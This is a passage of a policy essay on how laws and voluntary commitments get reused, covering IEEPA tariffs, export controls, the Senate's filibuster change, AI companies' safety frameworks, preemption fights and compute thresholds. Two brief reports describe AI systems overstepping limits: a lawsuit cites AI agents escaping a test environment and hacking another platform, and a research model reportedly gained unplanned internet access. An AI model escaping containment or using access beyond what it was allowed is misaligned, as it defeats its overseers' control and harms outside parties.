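Employers had other legal means of fighting unions. Loewe had also sued in state court, but according to the Samuel Gompers Papers, that suit never reached a trial on its merits because the federal case went first. When the Supreme Court upheld the order against the leaders of the Pullman railway strike in 1895, it relied on the government's general power over interstate commerce and the mails, not on the Sherman Act. The act added triple damages, in a single federal case, for a boycott that crossed state lines. Those damages threatened ordinary union members with ruin, which an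 order to end a strike did not do.

Congress tried to repair the act in 1914 with the Clayton Act, which declared that human labour "is not a commodity or article of commerce" and limited court orders against strikes. Samuel Gompers, the federation's president, compared it to Magna Carta. But in 1921 the Supreme Court decided that the new protection covered only workers in a dispute with their own employer, so a boycott like the hatters' remained illegal. Antitrust law left most union activity alone only after Congress passed a stronger statute in 1932 and a 1941 decision read the statutes together. The repair was slow partly because Congress had to rely on the same courts whose reading of the original act had made it necessary.

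### Emergency powers and tariffs

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the oddest of the five cases, because Congress wrote it to take power from presidents. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, trace the problem to 1917, when Congress gave President Wilson control over trade with wartime enemies. In 1933 President Roosevelt cited that law to close every American bank for four days, although the country was at peace and most of the transactions he stopped were domestic. Congress approved three days later and extended the law to any national emergency a president declared.

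Later presidents used the Trading with the Enemy Act for sanctions, gold and foreign investment, often relying on very old emergency declarations. In 1968 President Johnson limited American investment abroad under an emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950 over Korea. A Senate committee found in 1974 that the country had technically been in a state of emergency since March 1933.

Congress confined the 1917 law to wartime and wrote IEEPA for emergencies outside it. IEEPA required the president to declare a specific emergency about an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad and to report to Congress. The House committee wrote in its report that emergencies "are by their nature rare and brief". Under a companion law from 1976, the two houses could end an emergency by a vote that the president could not veto.

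That last safeguard was lost within a decade, when the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress could not overrule the executive by such votes. Congress replaced them with a resolution that the president can veto, so ending an emergency over the president's objection now takes two-thirds of both houses. Casey and colleagues report that presidents had declared 77 emergencies under IEEPA by 1 September 2025, and that 46 were still in effect, including the first, declared in 1979 during the Iranian hostage crisis.

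For almost half a century, no president had used IEEPA for tariffs. In February 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and put tariffs of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10% on most goods from China. In April he declared the trade deficit an emergency too and imposed tariffs of at least 10% on imports from almost every country. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. His lawyers relied on the act's permission to "regulate" importation.

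The Supreme Court rejected that reading by six votes to three on 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government could not name one statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. When Congress lets presidents set tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and normally attaches limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that only three of the six justices in the majority relied on a further argument, that courts should demand especially clear words before accepting that Congress has given away a power of such economic importance.

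A much older episode nearly helped the government. In 1971 President Nixon put a temporary 10% surcharge on imports. His proclamation did not mention the 1917 law, but his lawyers cited it when importers sued, and in 1975 an appeals court accepted the argument. Two years later Congress used the same words, "regulate" and "importation", in IEEPA. Justice Kavanaugh, in dissent, argued that Congress must therefore have understood them to cover tariffs. The majority answered that one limited opinion from an intermediate court had not settled their meaning. The legal defence of a surcharge that lasted less than five months still helped win three votes on the Supreme Court more than fifty years later, which is close to the strongest effect that precedent in the second sense, an executive reading of a statute, can have.

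Importers then wanted their money back. The government had collected about $166 billion from more than 330,000 of them and had repaid over $115 billion by August 2026, according to *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026). The administration wanted to pay only those who had sued. In November, lawyers for importers who had not sued, many of them small businesses, asked the trade court to order automatic refunds for everyone. The complete victory in court came a year after the first tariffs, and some importers were still waiting for refunds nine months later.

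The president replaced the tariffs with a 10% tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which no president had used before either. Section 122 allows tariffs of at most 15% for 150 days to deal with balance-of-payments deficits. The president's lawyers had earlier told an appeals court that it did not have "any obvious application here". *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall* (Wiseman, 2026) reported that, with the 150 days due to end on 24 July, officials were preparing longer-lasting tariffs under Section 301 of the same act, which requires findings about unfair practices by particular countries. Monthly tariff revenue had fallen from a peak of $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March and April.

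The revenue figures give a rough idea of how much IEEPA added. After the ruling, the Treasury was still collecting about 70% of the peak, although payments lag behind policy and importers change what they buy. President Trump could have raised tariffs without IEEPA, but some would have required investigations and hearings, and others would have been subject to caps and deadlines. IEEPA let him act quickly and without those limits, which Congress had meant to prevent in 1977. He could do this because the act used a broad verb and let the president trigger its powers himself, and he was hard to stop because Congress had lost the ability to block him with a vote he couldn't veto.

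### Export controls on hacking tools

During the Arab Spring of 2011, activists discovered that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* describes how campaigners such as Privacy International pressed the British government to restrict sales of the software. Britain and France took the matter to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology and control exports under their own laws. In December 2013 the group added "intrusion software" to its lists.

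Drafting the control was difficult because spyware and security research use many of the same techniques. The definition covered software that gets past a device's defences to take data or change how a program runs. Members agreed to control the equipment and software for creating, delivering or communicating with such code, and the technical knowledge for developing it. A researcher who finds a flaw in a phone often writes a small program to prove it exists and sends the program to the manufacturer, perhaps in another country. An early commentary in Just Security asked whether a clause aimed at finished weapons would also restrict people from sharing knowledge about flaws.

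In May 2015, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), which runs most American export controls, proposed a rule to carry out the agreement and invited comments. Security companies and researchers objected strongly. That autumn, before any American rule was in place, HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because complying with the controls was difficult. Contestants there report flaws so that manufacturers can fix them.

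The US government dropped its proposal and promised to try to have the intrusion software controls deleted, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States Update*. Deleting them required the consent of all 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. At the end of 2016, the members agreed only to minor wording changes, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement*.

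A year later, in 2017, the Wassenaar members accepted exemptions. People may now share information across borders to fix a vulnerability or respond to an attack without an export licence, according to The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017), which quotes Katie Moussouris, a security expert who took part in the talks. The controls stayed on the list, and the United States adopted a narrower version in 2021. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes to 2017 Lists*, the 2017 meeting also had to raise a limit on the speed of exported computers from 16 to 29 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations a second). Limits of this kind go out of date quickly as ordinary computers improve.

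This case fits the four questions less well than the others because the threat came from the original text, applied by people who shared its aim, and not from a later official reusing the controls for a new purpose. Governments already had licensing systems, which US officials would later apply to AI models, but without the 2013 entry they would have had little reason to ask a researcher for a licence to report a bug. Enforcing the entry literally would have left dissidents worse off, because the security of their phones depends on researchers finding flaws before spies do. The drafters defined the danger by what the code does. Defining it by the buyer or the intended use would have spared most researchers, but exporters could have evaded the controls more easily by lying.

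### The Senate's confirmation votes

Until 2013 the US Senate needed 60 of its 100 votes to end debate on a nominee, so 41 senators could block a judge. Republicans were using this power against three of President Obama's nominees to the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to regulation. On 21 November 2013 Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, asked for a ruling that a simple majority could end debate on any nominee except one to the Supreme Court. The presiding officer ruled against him, as the written rule required. The Democrats then overturned the ruling by 52 votes to 48, which changed how the Senate would read the rule from then on without amending its text.

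Within two months, the Senate confirmed all three judges the Democrats wanted. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, told Democrats they would regret the change, perhaps sooner than they expected. By April 2017 Republicans held the majority, and Democrats were blocking Neil Gorsuch's nomination to the Supreme Court. McConnell cited the precedent of November 2013, and the Senate extended it to Supreme Court nominees, again by 52 to 48. The Senate then confirmed Gorsuch with 54 votes, Brett Kavanaugh with 50 in 2018 and Amy Coney Barrett with 52 in 2020. In September 2025 Republicans used the same method again to confirm lower-ranking officials in groups.

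In this case, more plainly than in the other four, the later actor had the power without the precedent. Any Senate majority can overturn a ruling on procedure. Republicans had threatened to do it for judges in 2005, until fourteen senators from both parties made a deal. In 2017 McConnell had the votes and a Supreme Court seat to fill, and it is hard to believe that the lack of an earlier example would have stopped him.

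But a majority that has this power may not use it. Majorities of both parties have had the same power over ordinary legislation and have repeatedly declined to use it, partly because they feared what the other side would do next. After 2013, that fear no longer applied to nominees, because the Democrats had already gone first. McConnell could present his own step as a small extension and blame the Democrats for the large one. In the earlier model, *k* was probably low but above zero.

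McConnell's extension served Reid's original aim if that aim was to let presidents fill vacancies, but defeated it if the aim was a less conservative judiciary. Even then, the effect on individual cases was hard to predict, since Gorsuch and Barrett both voted against President Trump's tariffs in 2026.

### A procedure that kept its purpose

Estimating how often laws are turned to unintended uses would require also counting the laws that were not. IEEPA, for example, is one of more than a hundred emergency statutes, and its history is well known because presidents use it more than any other. A fair count would include the other emergency statutes, along with antitrust and environmental laws that nobody has written case studies about. One procedure that has lasted can at least suggest what to look for.

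The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires a federal agency that wants to make a binding rule to publish a proposal, take comments from anyone, and explain its final decision. Congress passed it after the New Deal had multiplied federal agencies, so that unelected officials could not impose rules without hearing from the people affected. The Act still serves that purpose. For example, when the agency asked for comments on its proposed rule on hacking tools, it learned that it had misjudged the effect on researchers and dropped the rule before it became binding.

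Courts have enforced the notice-and-comment requirement against presidents of both parties. In 2015 an appeals court stopped President Obama's plan to shield millions of immigrants from deportation, partly because officials had skipped the comment stage. In 2018 courts blocked one of President Trump's restrictions on asylum, partly for the same reason. Plaintiffs in a May 2025 lawsuit over the end of duty-free treatment for small parcels also argue that such a change needs notice and comment.

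The comment requirement has probably lasted mainly because, unlike IEEPA, it imposes work on officials and gives them no power they could redirect. People with something to lose can also enforce it in court, so it does not depend on the goodwill of the government in office. And each party expects to be in opposition again, when it will want the requirement itself.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 has drawbacks, and well-funded groups are better at using it than others, as Balla's study of doctors' fees suggested. People also bring NEPA lawsuits under the act, so some of the delay to wind farms is due to it. Its public comment requirement has exceptions for urgent matters and foreign affairs, and the act does not cover the president's own decisions. President Trump could therefore raise his "reciprocal" tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84% in April 2025, and to 125% the next day,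 without seeking comments.

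## Voluntary commitments as a substitute for law and as evidence in court

Usually nobody can make a company keep a voluntary commitment, whereas outsiders can enforce the public comment requirement in court. A company can therefore quietly rewrite its commitment to weaken it, or offer it to lawmakers in place of a statute. Its public statements also stay on record, and an opponent can use them in a lawsuit.

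### How companies kept the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored the fifteen original signatories and Apple, which joined in July 2024. For each indicator, they looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

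The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Scores were lowest on the protection of model weights, where eleven companies got zero and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the company scores it reports average 17%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, in both cases for their agreements with the US safety institute.

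A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against theft in detail. Some high scores are also uninformative. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that made no such models got full marks. The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments.

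The paper's firmest finding is that the White House set up no way to check compliance, so more than a year after most of the companies signed, an outsider could confirm only about half of what they had promised. The July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that stayed behind the leaders could sign without committing to anything for its own models. The September version fixed this by referring to each company's own most advanced model. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment.

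### How companies loosened their safety frameworks

The safety frameworks that companies publish are more specific than the White House list, so changes to them are easier to see. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic promised that if a model showed a certain ability, such as substantial help with making biological weapons, the company would have stronger safeguards in place before it went further. It called this a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it lacked such measures.

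Anthropic dropped that language on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company could not meet some of the highest requirements alone. A report by the research organization RAND had concluded that its strictest standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible".

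Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, makes the broader argument that pausing alone can backfire. It starts from the claim that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one developer pauses to add safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models, along with some of its influence. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

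This argument assumes that rivals would ignore a pause. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, and might have prompted others to act. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its competitors can use the same reasoning, and most probably do. If they all act on it, none of them will pause. The logical remedy is regulation that binds every developer, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic has pushed for that less than its own argument requires.

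They were still fairly positive about the revision. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to admit it. The new policy keeps the existing safeguards and adds a regular risk report, which also covers some models that only Anthropic's staff use. They thought it was better to drop the promise openly than to leave it in place when the company would not have followed it.

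People also dispute whether Anthropic ever made a firm promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and that the policy's text had warned of this, but he conceded that people could easily get the impression that it was binding. A commenter on the copy posted to the discussion forum LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him the policy was an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. If so, Anthropic gained some trust that the policy's text did not justify.

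Both Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* connect a company's safeguards to what its rivals do, but the wording varies a good deal:

| Framework | When weaker safeguards are allowed | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent | Act only in consultation with government authorities, and present the case for it publicly as far as possible |
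| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Make a serious case to the US government for regulation |
| Anthropic, 2026 | By default, for the strictest safeguards | Delay if it has a clear lead, or if every relevant rival can show that its own risks are contained |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this | Announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |

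Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 likewise said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Two of OpenAI's conditions for relaxing its rules weaken as the world gets more dangerous. Once one company has released a model that can help with a cyberattack, a second such model adds less risk, so it is easier to argue that overall risk has not risen meaningfully. A promise to stay above the least careful rival means little if that rival has almost no safeguards. If every developer had this clause, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them. The duty to announce the change is probably the best protection, because a company would have to explain to customers and officials why it was relaxing its rules. Rivals can also raise standards. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's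 better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost.

Anthropic's revision soon affected what it was required to do. On 10 November 2026, it said in an amended securities filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Under the old wording, it would have had to show adequate safeguards or stop, unless it used its escape clause. It now has to pursue ambitious security research, keep detailed logs of its AI development and publish its findings for outside review. It has to delay development only in the two situations in the table. Anthropic might not have paused under the old policy either, but it would have had to give a public reason.

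OpenAI has moved the other way in some respects. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began rewriting its framework in August 2026, as its Astra model approached the highest danger level for hacking, and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach that level and needed stronger safeguards. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). During the pause, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.

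A company can evidently withstand stopping alone for eleven days. But Anthropic's argument is about pauses long enough for rivals to overtake the company that stops, and OpenAI's experience does not settle that. The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Cooperation in exchange for relief from state law

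A company can also use a promise to argue that lawmakers do not need to act. In March 2025, when the Trump administration was collecting proposals for a national AI plan, OpenAI proposed protecting companies from liability if they voluntarily worked with a federal testing body, perhaps a remodelled safety institute. The protection would include preemption, meaning that federal law would displace state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI argued that hundreds of state bills could create a patchwork of rules that would slow American companies and help China.

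That August, it made a similar request in a letter to California Governor Gavin Newsom. It recommended that the state treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

There is a reasonable case for this, since one expert tester is better than fifty inexperienced ones and only the federal government can use classified knowledge to test for weapons risks. But a voluntary agreement is a poor substitute for a state law. A company has to obey a law it dislikes until the legislature changes it, while either side can leave a memorandum of understanding at any time. Under OpenAI's proposal, a company that left would presumably have lost its protection, but companies would still have negotiated the testing terms with an agency that wanted them to stay.

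The safety institute made the offer more attractive because OpenAI could point to an existing federal body and an agreement it had already signed. But OpenAI did not need the institute to oppose state law. In August 2024, the month it signed that agreement, it had already opposed SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, arguing in part that frontier AI was a federal matter.

Supporters of preemption have had little success in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then signed an executive order on preemption on 11 December 2025. A president cannot displace state law by order, so the order put indirect pressure on states. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered burdensome, and threatened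 some states' federal broadband money. It also asked for a draft bill to preempt state laws.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft House bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). It would also put existing federal AI programmes into statute (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

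Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. Stan (2026) wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a tougher draft that would override state AI laws, but also give developers a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Congress had not regulated AI by mid-November, but Swenson (2026) wrote then in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that this might change because Democrats had just won back control of both houses.

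The concessions sought in exchange for preempting state law have grown. In March 2025 OpenAI offered voluntary testing in return for relief from state law. By September 2026 negotiators were asking for binding duties and a federal power to stop a release. Voluntary cooperation may have made a federal deal seem more natural, but so far it has not produced one.

### Company influence on the rules

OpenAI's proposal was public, but companies can also influence policy in less visible ways. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on American AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies affect which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned information management. The experts mostly worried that regulatory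 capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals.

These numbers reflect what the experts thought worth mentioning, not how much each method achieved. The experts' concern also differs from Stigler's theory, because a company that prefers no state rules is not asking for a barrier against newcomers.

Newer work disagrees about how likely regulatory capture is. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to it because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who know little about AI have to ask those companies for advice. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that large technology companies have rarely lobbied for new barriers against competitors in recent decades, though they have often exploited existing rules. It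 predicts at least as much trouble from groups that AI threatens, such as lawyers, universities and the healthcare industry, which might capture a central regulator to protect their own work.

The companies and their investors disagree about AI regulation, which complicates any simple account of regulatory capture. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped back a political fund of more than $100 million that opposed strict AI rules. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 that September, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Officials who hear from both sides are harder to capture, though they still depend on the industry for most of their information about frontier models.

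### Warnings as evidence

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported the next day that no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

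The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A court can order a company to stop such a practice, but a private plaintiff must first show that it has lost money or property. The practices the groups call unlawful include developing superintelligence and using AI systems to improve themselves.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in July, when AI agents escaped from their test environment at OpenAI and hacked into another company's platform. The plaintiffs then quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite Anthropic's recent securities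 filing, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Statements like these are useful evidence in court. Courts normally restrict second-hand statements, but they make an exception for what a party to the case has said. A chief executive's warning is also persuasive because he knows the technology and has a financial reason to play down its dangers. After such a warning, it is difficult for the company to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Plaintiffs can use promises in a similar way. If a company has said that a safeguard is necessary and then releases a model without it, a plaintiff can use the company's own standard to argue that the release was careless.

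One objection to such lawsuits is that they punish candour. If a company's honest warning becomes the main evidence against it, its lawyers will tell it to say less next time, and the public will learn less about the risks. The concern is serious because most of what outsiders know about frontier models comes from their developers. Companies that publish detailed risk reports also give plaintiffs far more material than companies that publish nothing.

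The November suit only partly supports this objection. The plaintiffs evidently did not choose defendants only by how alarming their warnings were, since they also sued Meta, and the statement they quote from Mark Zuckerberg is milder than most of the others. He listed concerns about misuse in hacking and biology and about whether humanity would keep control of superintelligence, but gave no odds of disaster. Many of the warnings are also much older than any commitment. Musk spoke of "summoning the demon" in 2014, and Altman published his warning in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, so OpenAI's lawyers may well dispute that it counts as the company's statement.

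Staying silent is not necessarily safer. A company selling shares has to tell investors about serious risks, so Anthropic could not have left the subject out of its filing. A company that hides a known danger may also face a worse lawsuit after an accident than one that warned of it. So far, the suit does not seem to have made OpenAI quieter. Within three weeks, Altman and Brockman had publicly proposed limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). This is one company over a short period, and the suit may have a greater effect if the plaintiffs win.

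The plaintiffs would say they are objecting to conduct, because in their view the companies described an intolerable danger and then continued to create it. But a company that acts on its own warnings may also be sued. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that in September 2026 another set of plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers. Antitrust law can reach agreements among people who are not trying to build a monopoly, as it did in the case of the Danbury hatters.

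Together, the two suits put developers in a difficult position. A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, one that agrees with them to slow down risks an antitrust claim, and one that continues while warning of disaster gives its opponents evidence. Binding rules for all developers would remove much of this difficulty, so the companies now have a reason they lacked in 2023 to want a statute.

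### From promise to statute

Defenders of voluntary commitments reply that the promises did lead to law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The two laws define covered developers differently.

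Anthropic says that the principles behind its policy and others like it helped inform these laws and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but Williams and Freund also describe company frameworks as a foundation for all three. The findings in SB 53 support them, because the California legislature noted there that major developers had already made published frameworks a best practice, and that not all of them were reporting consistently enough. This is close to what the White House and Dan Hendrycks had predicted, except that the states acted instead of Congress.

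The legislature adopted the form of the promises more than their substance. SB 53 does not set a level of acceptable risk or require a company to pause. The company decides what its framework contains and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. Anthropic removed its pause language less than two months after SB 53 took effect. It gave reasons other than SB 53 for the change, which the law permitted.

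Penalties also give companies a reason to separate legal requirements from voluntary commitments. OpenAI now has a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations, alongside its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Separate documents may be sensible, since the laws use different definitions. But if a state can fine a company only for violating the narrower document, the company can weaken its more ambitious promises with as little consequence as before.

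The history of SB 53 can also be read as evidence of capture, because the companies had in effect written the first draft of the rules that now govern them. This influence need not be sinister, since lawmakers had no other working model and a duty to follow one's own published rules is more than most industries accept voluntarily. But rules based on what companies already do tend to leave out whatever none of them wanted to do. A federal bar on state laws about model development would probably suspend both statutes, so the benefit of the companies' promises may depend on what Congress puts in their place.

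### The four questions

In each of these cases, later actors reused a document or a practice. Nobody gained a new legal power from a voluntary commitment, which limits how much harm the commitments could have caused.

Most of the later uses would have been possible without the earlier instruments. Companies had reasons to fight state law before any institute tested a model, and the nonprofits could have written much of their complaint from interviews and blog posts. In both cases *k*, the share of the harm that depends on the earlier instrument, is probably low. Dilution needs a different comparison because it can only happen to a promise that was made. The alternative is no promise at all, and Anthropic's current policy still requires more of the company than no policy would. The promises did net harm only if they delayed legislation by making it look unnecessary, and there is little evidence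 that they did. Congress has failed to pass many kinds of bills, and the states that did legislate used the promises as a model.

The uses also differ in whether they serve the original aim of reducing risk. A company that drops a safeguard because a rival lacks one works against that aim, at least in the short term. Preemption would also work against it if it replaced state duties with voluntary testing, but perhaps not if it came with the powers in the Senate draft. The nonprofits share the aim and are pursuing it by much harsher means than the signatories expected.

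The commitments were easy to weaken because companies could revise their frameworks on their own, and the White House promises had no reporting date and no outside check. Requiring signatories to report after six months would have been a small burden in 2023 and would have shown early which promises they were keeping.

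## Compute thresholds after their first use

A number in a law stays there until officials or legislators change it, whereas a company can rewrite its own safety framework at any time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations. Within two years, a federal bureau had used the same figure to restrict exports, and California had used it to decide which developers to regulate.

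### Estimating a model's training compute

Developers can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Here *C* is the compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers, including its weights), and *D* is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more.

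Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

*C* ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, nearly four times the EU threshold and 38% of the American one. EU law therefore presumes that a model trained with this much compute poses systemic risk, while Executive Order 14110 would not have required a report on it. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations with the same 405 billion parameters.

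The formula covers only the main training run, and laws differ in what else they count. American export officials, for example, later included fine-tuning but left out the collection and curation of training data. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that the industry has no standard way to measure or report compute, and that companies might find creative ways to count it. A developer near a threshold may have some choice about whether to fall above or below it.

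### From a reporting duty to an export restriction

The 2023 figure was roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4, and no known model had reached it. The order was meant to give officials notice of the next generation of models before release. The figure did not need to be very accurate for this purpose, because the developer of a harmless model would only have filed an unnecessary report.

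Lawmakers and officials then attached other duties to the same number:

| Measure | What 10^26 operations triggered | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Reports to the Commerce Department on training, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, passed August 2024 | Safety plans and a way to shut the model down, if the compute also cost over $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
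| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | A licence to export the weights of a closed model | Unenforced since May 2025 |
| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | Public reports on new models and reports of serious incidents, plus a safety framework if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's export bureau proposed a permanent reporting rule that kept the interim figure of 10^26, but President Trump revoked the executive order before the rule became final.

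By then the same bureau had used the 10^26 threshold in a much stricter rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published five days before President Biden left office, mainly limited exports of AI chips. It also added a classification, 4E091, to the list of technology that needs an export licence. This classification covered the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless the developer had published them. It applied even to models trained abroad if the developer had used chips made with American technology.

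Officials would normally refuse a licence unless the weights were going to one of 18 allied countries, such as Japan or Germany. Companies based in those countries would not need a licence if they met security requirements.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave its own reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations rather than relying on the 2023 order. Government experts agreed that models trained with that much compute would make it much easier to threaten national security. Weaker models had also "shown concerning capabilities", but people were already storing them around the world, so a licence requirement would have achieved little. The bureau chose 10^26 partly because officials could still contain models at that level.

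The export rule's use of the 10^26 threshold only partly fitted the reason for choosing that number in 2023. Both the export rule and the earlier reporting duty were aimed at the next generation of models. But the reporting duty gave officials information to judge a model, whereas under the export rule the operation count was enough to make refusal likely. Wrongly including a harmless model therefore had far more serious consequences under the export rule.

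The bureau softened the threshold by exempting all open models and any closed model less capable than the best open one, so the effective threshold would have risen as open models improved. The US safety institute and the Department of Energy were to help decide which closed models qualified, which would have given the institute, founded to run voluntary tests, a role in export licensing.

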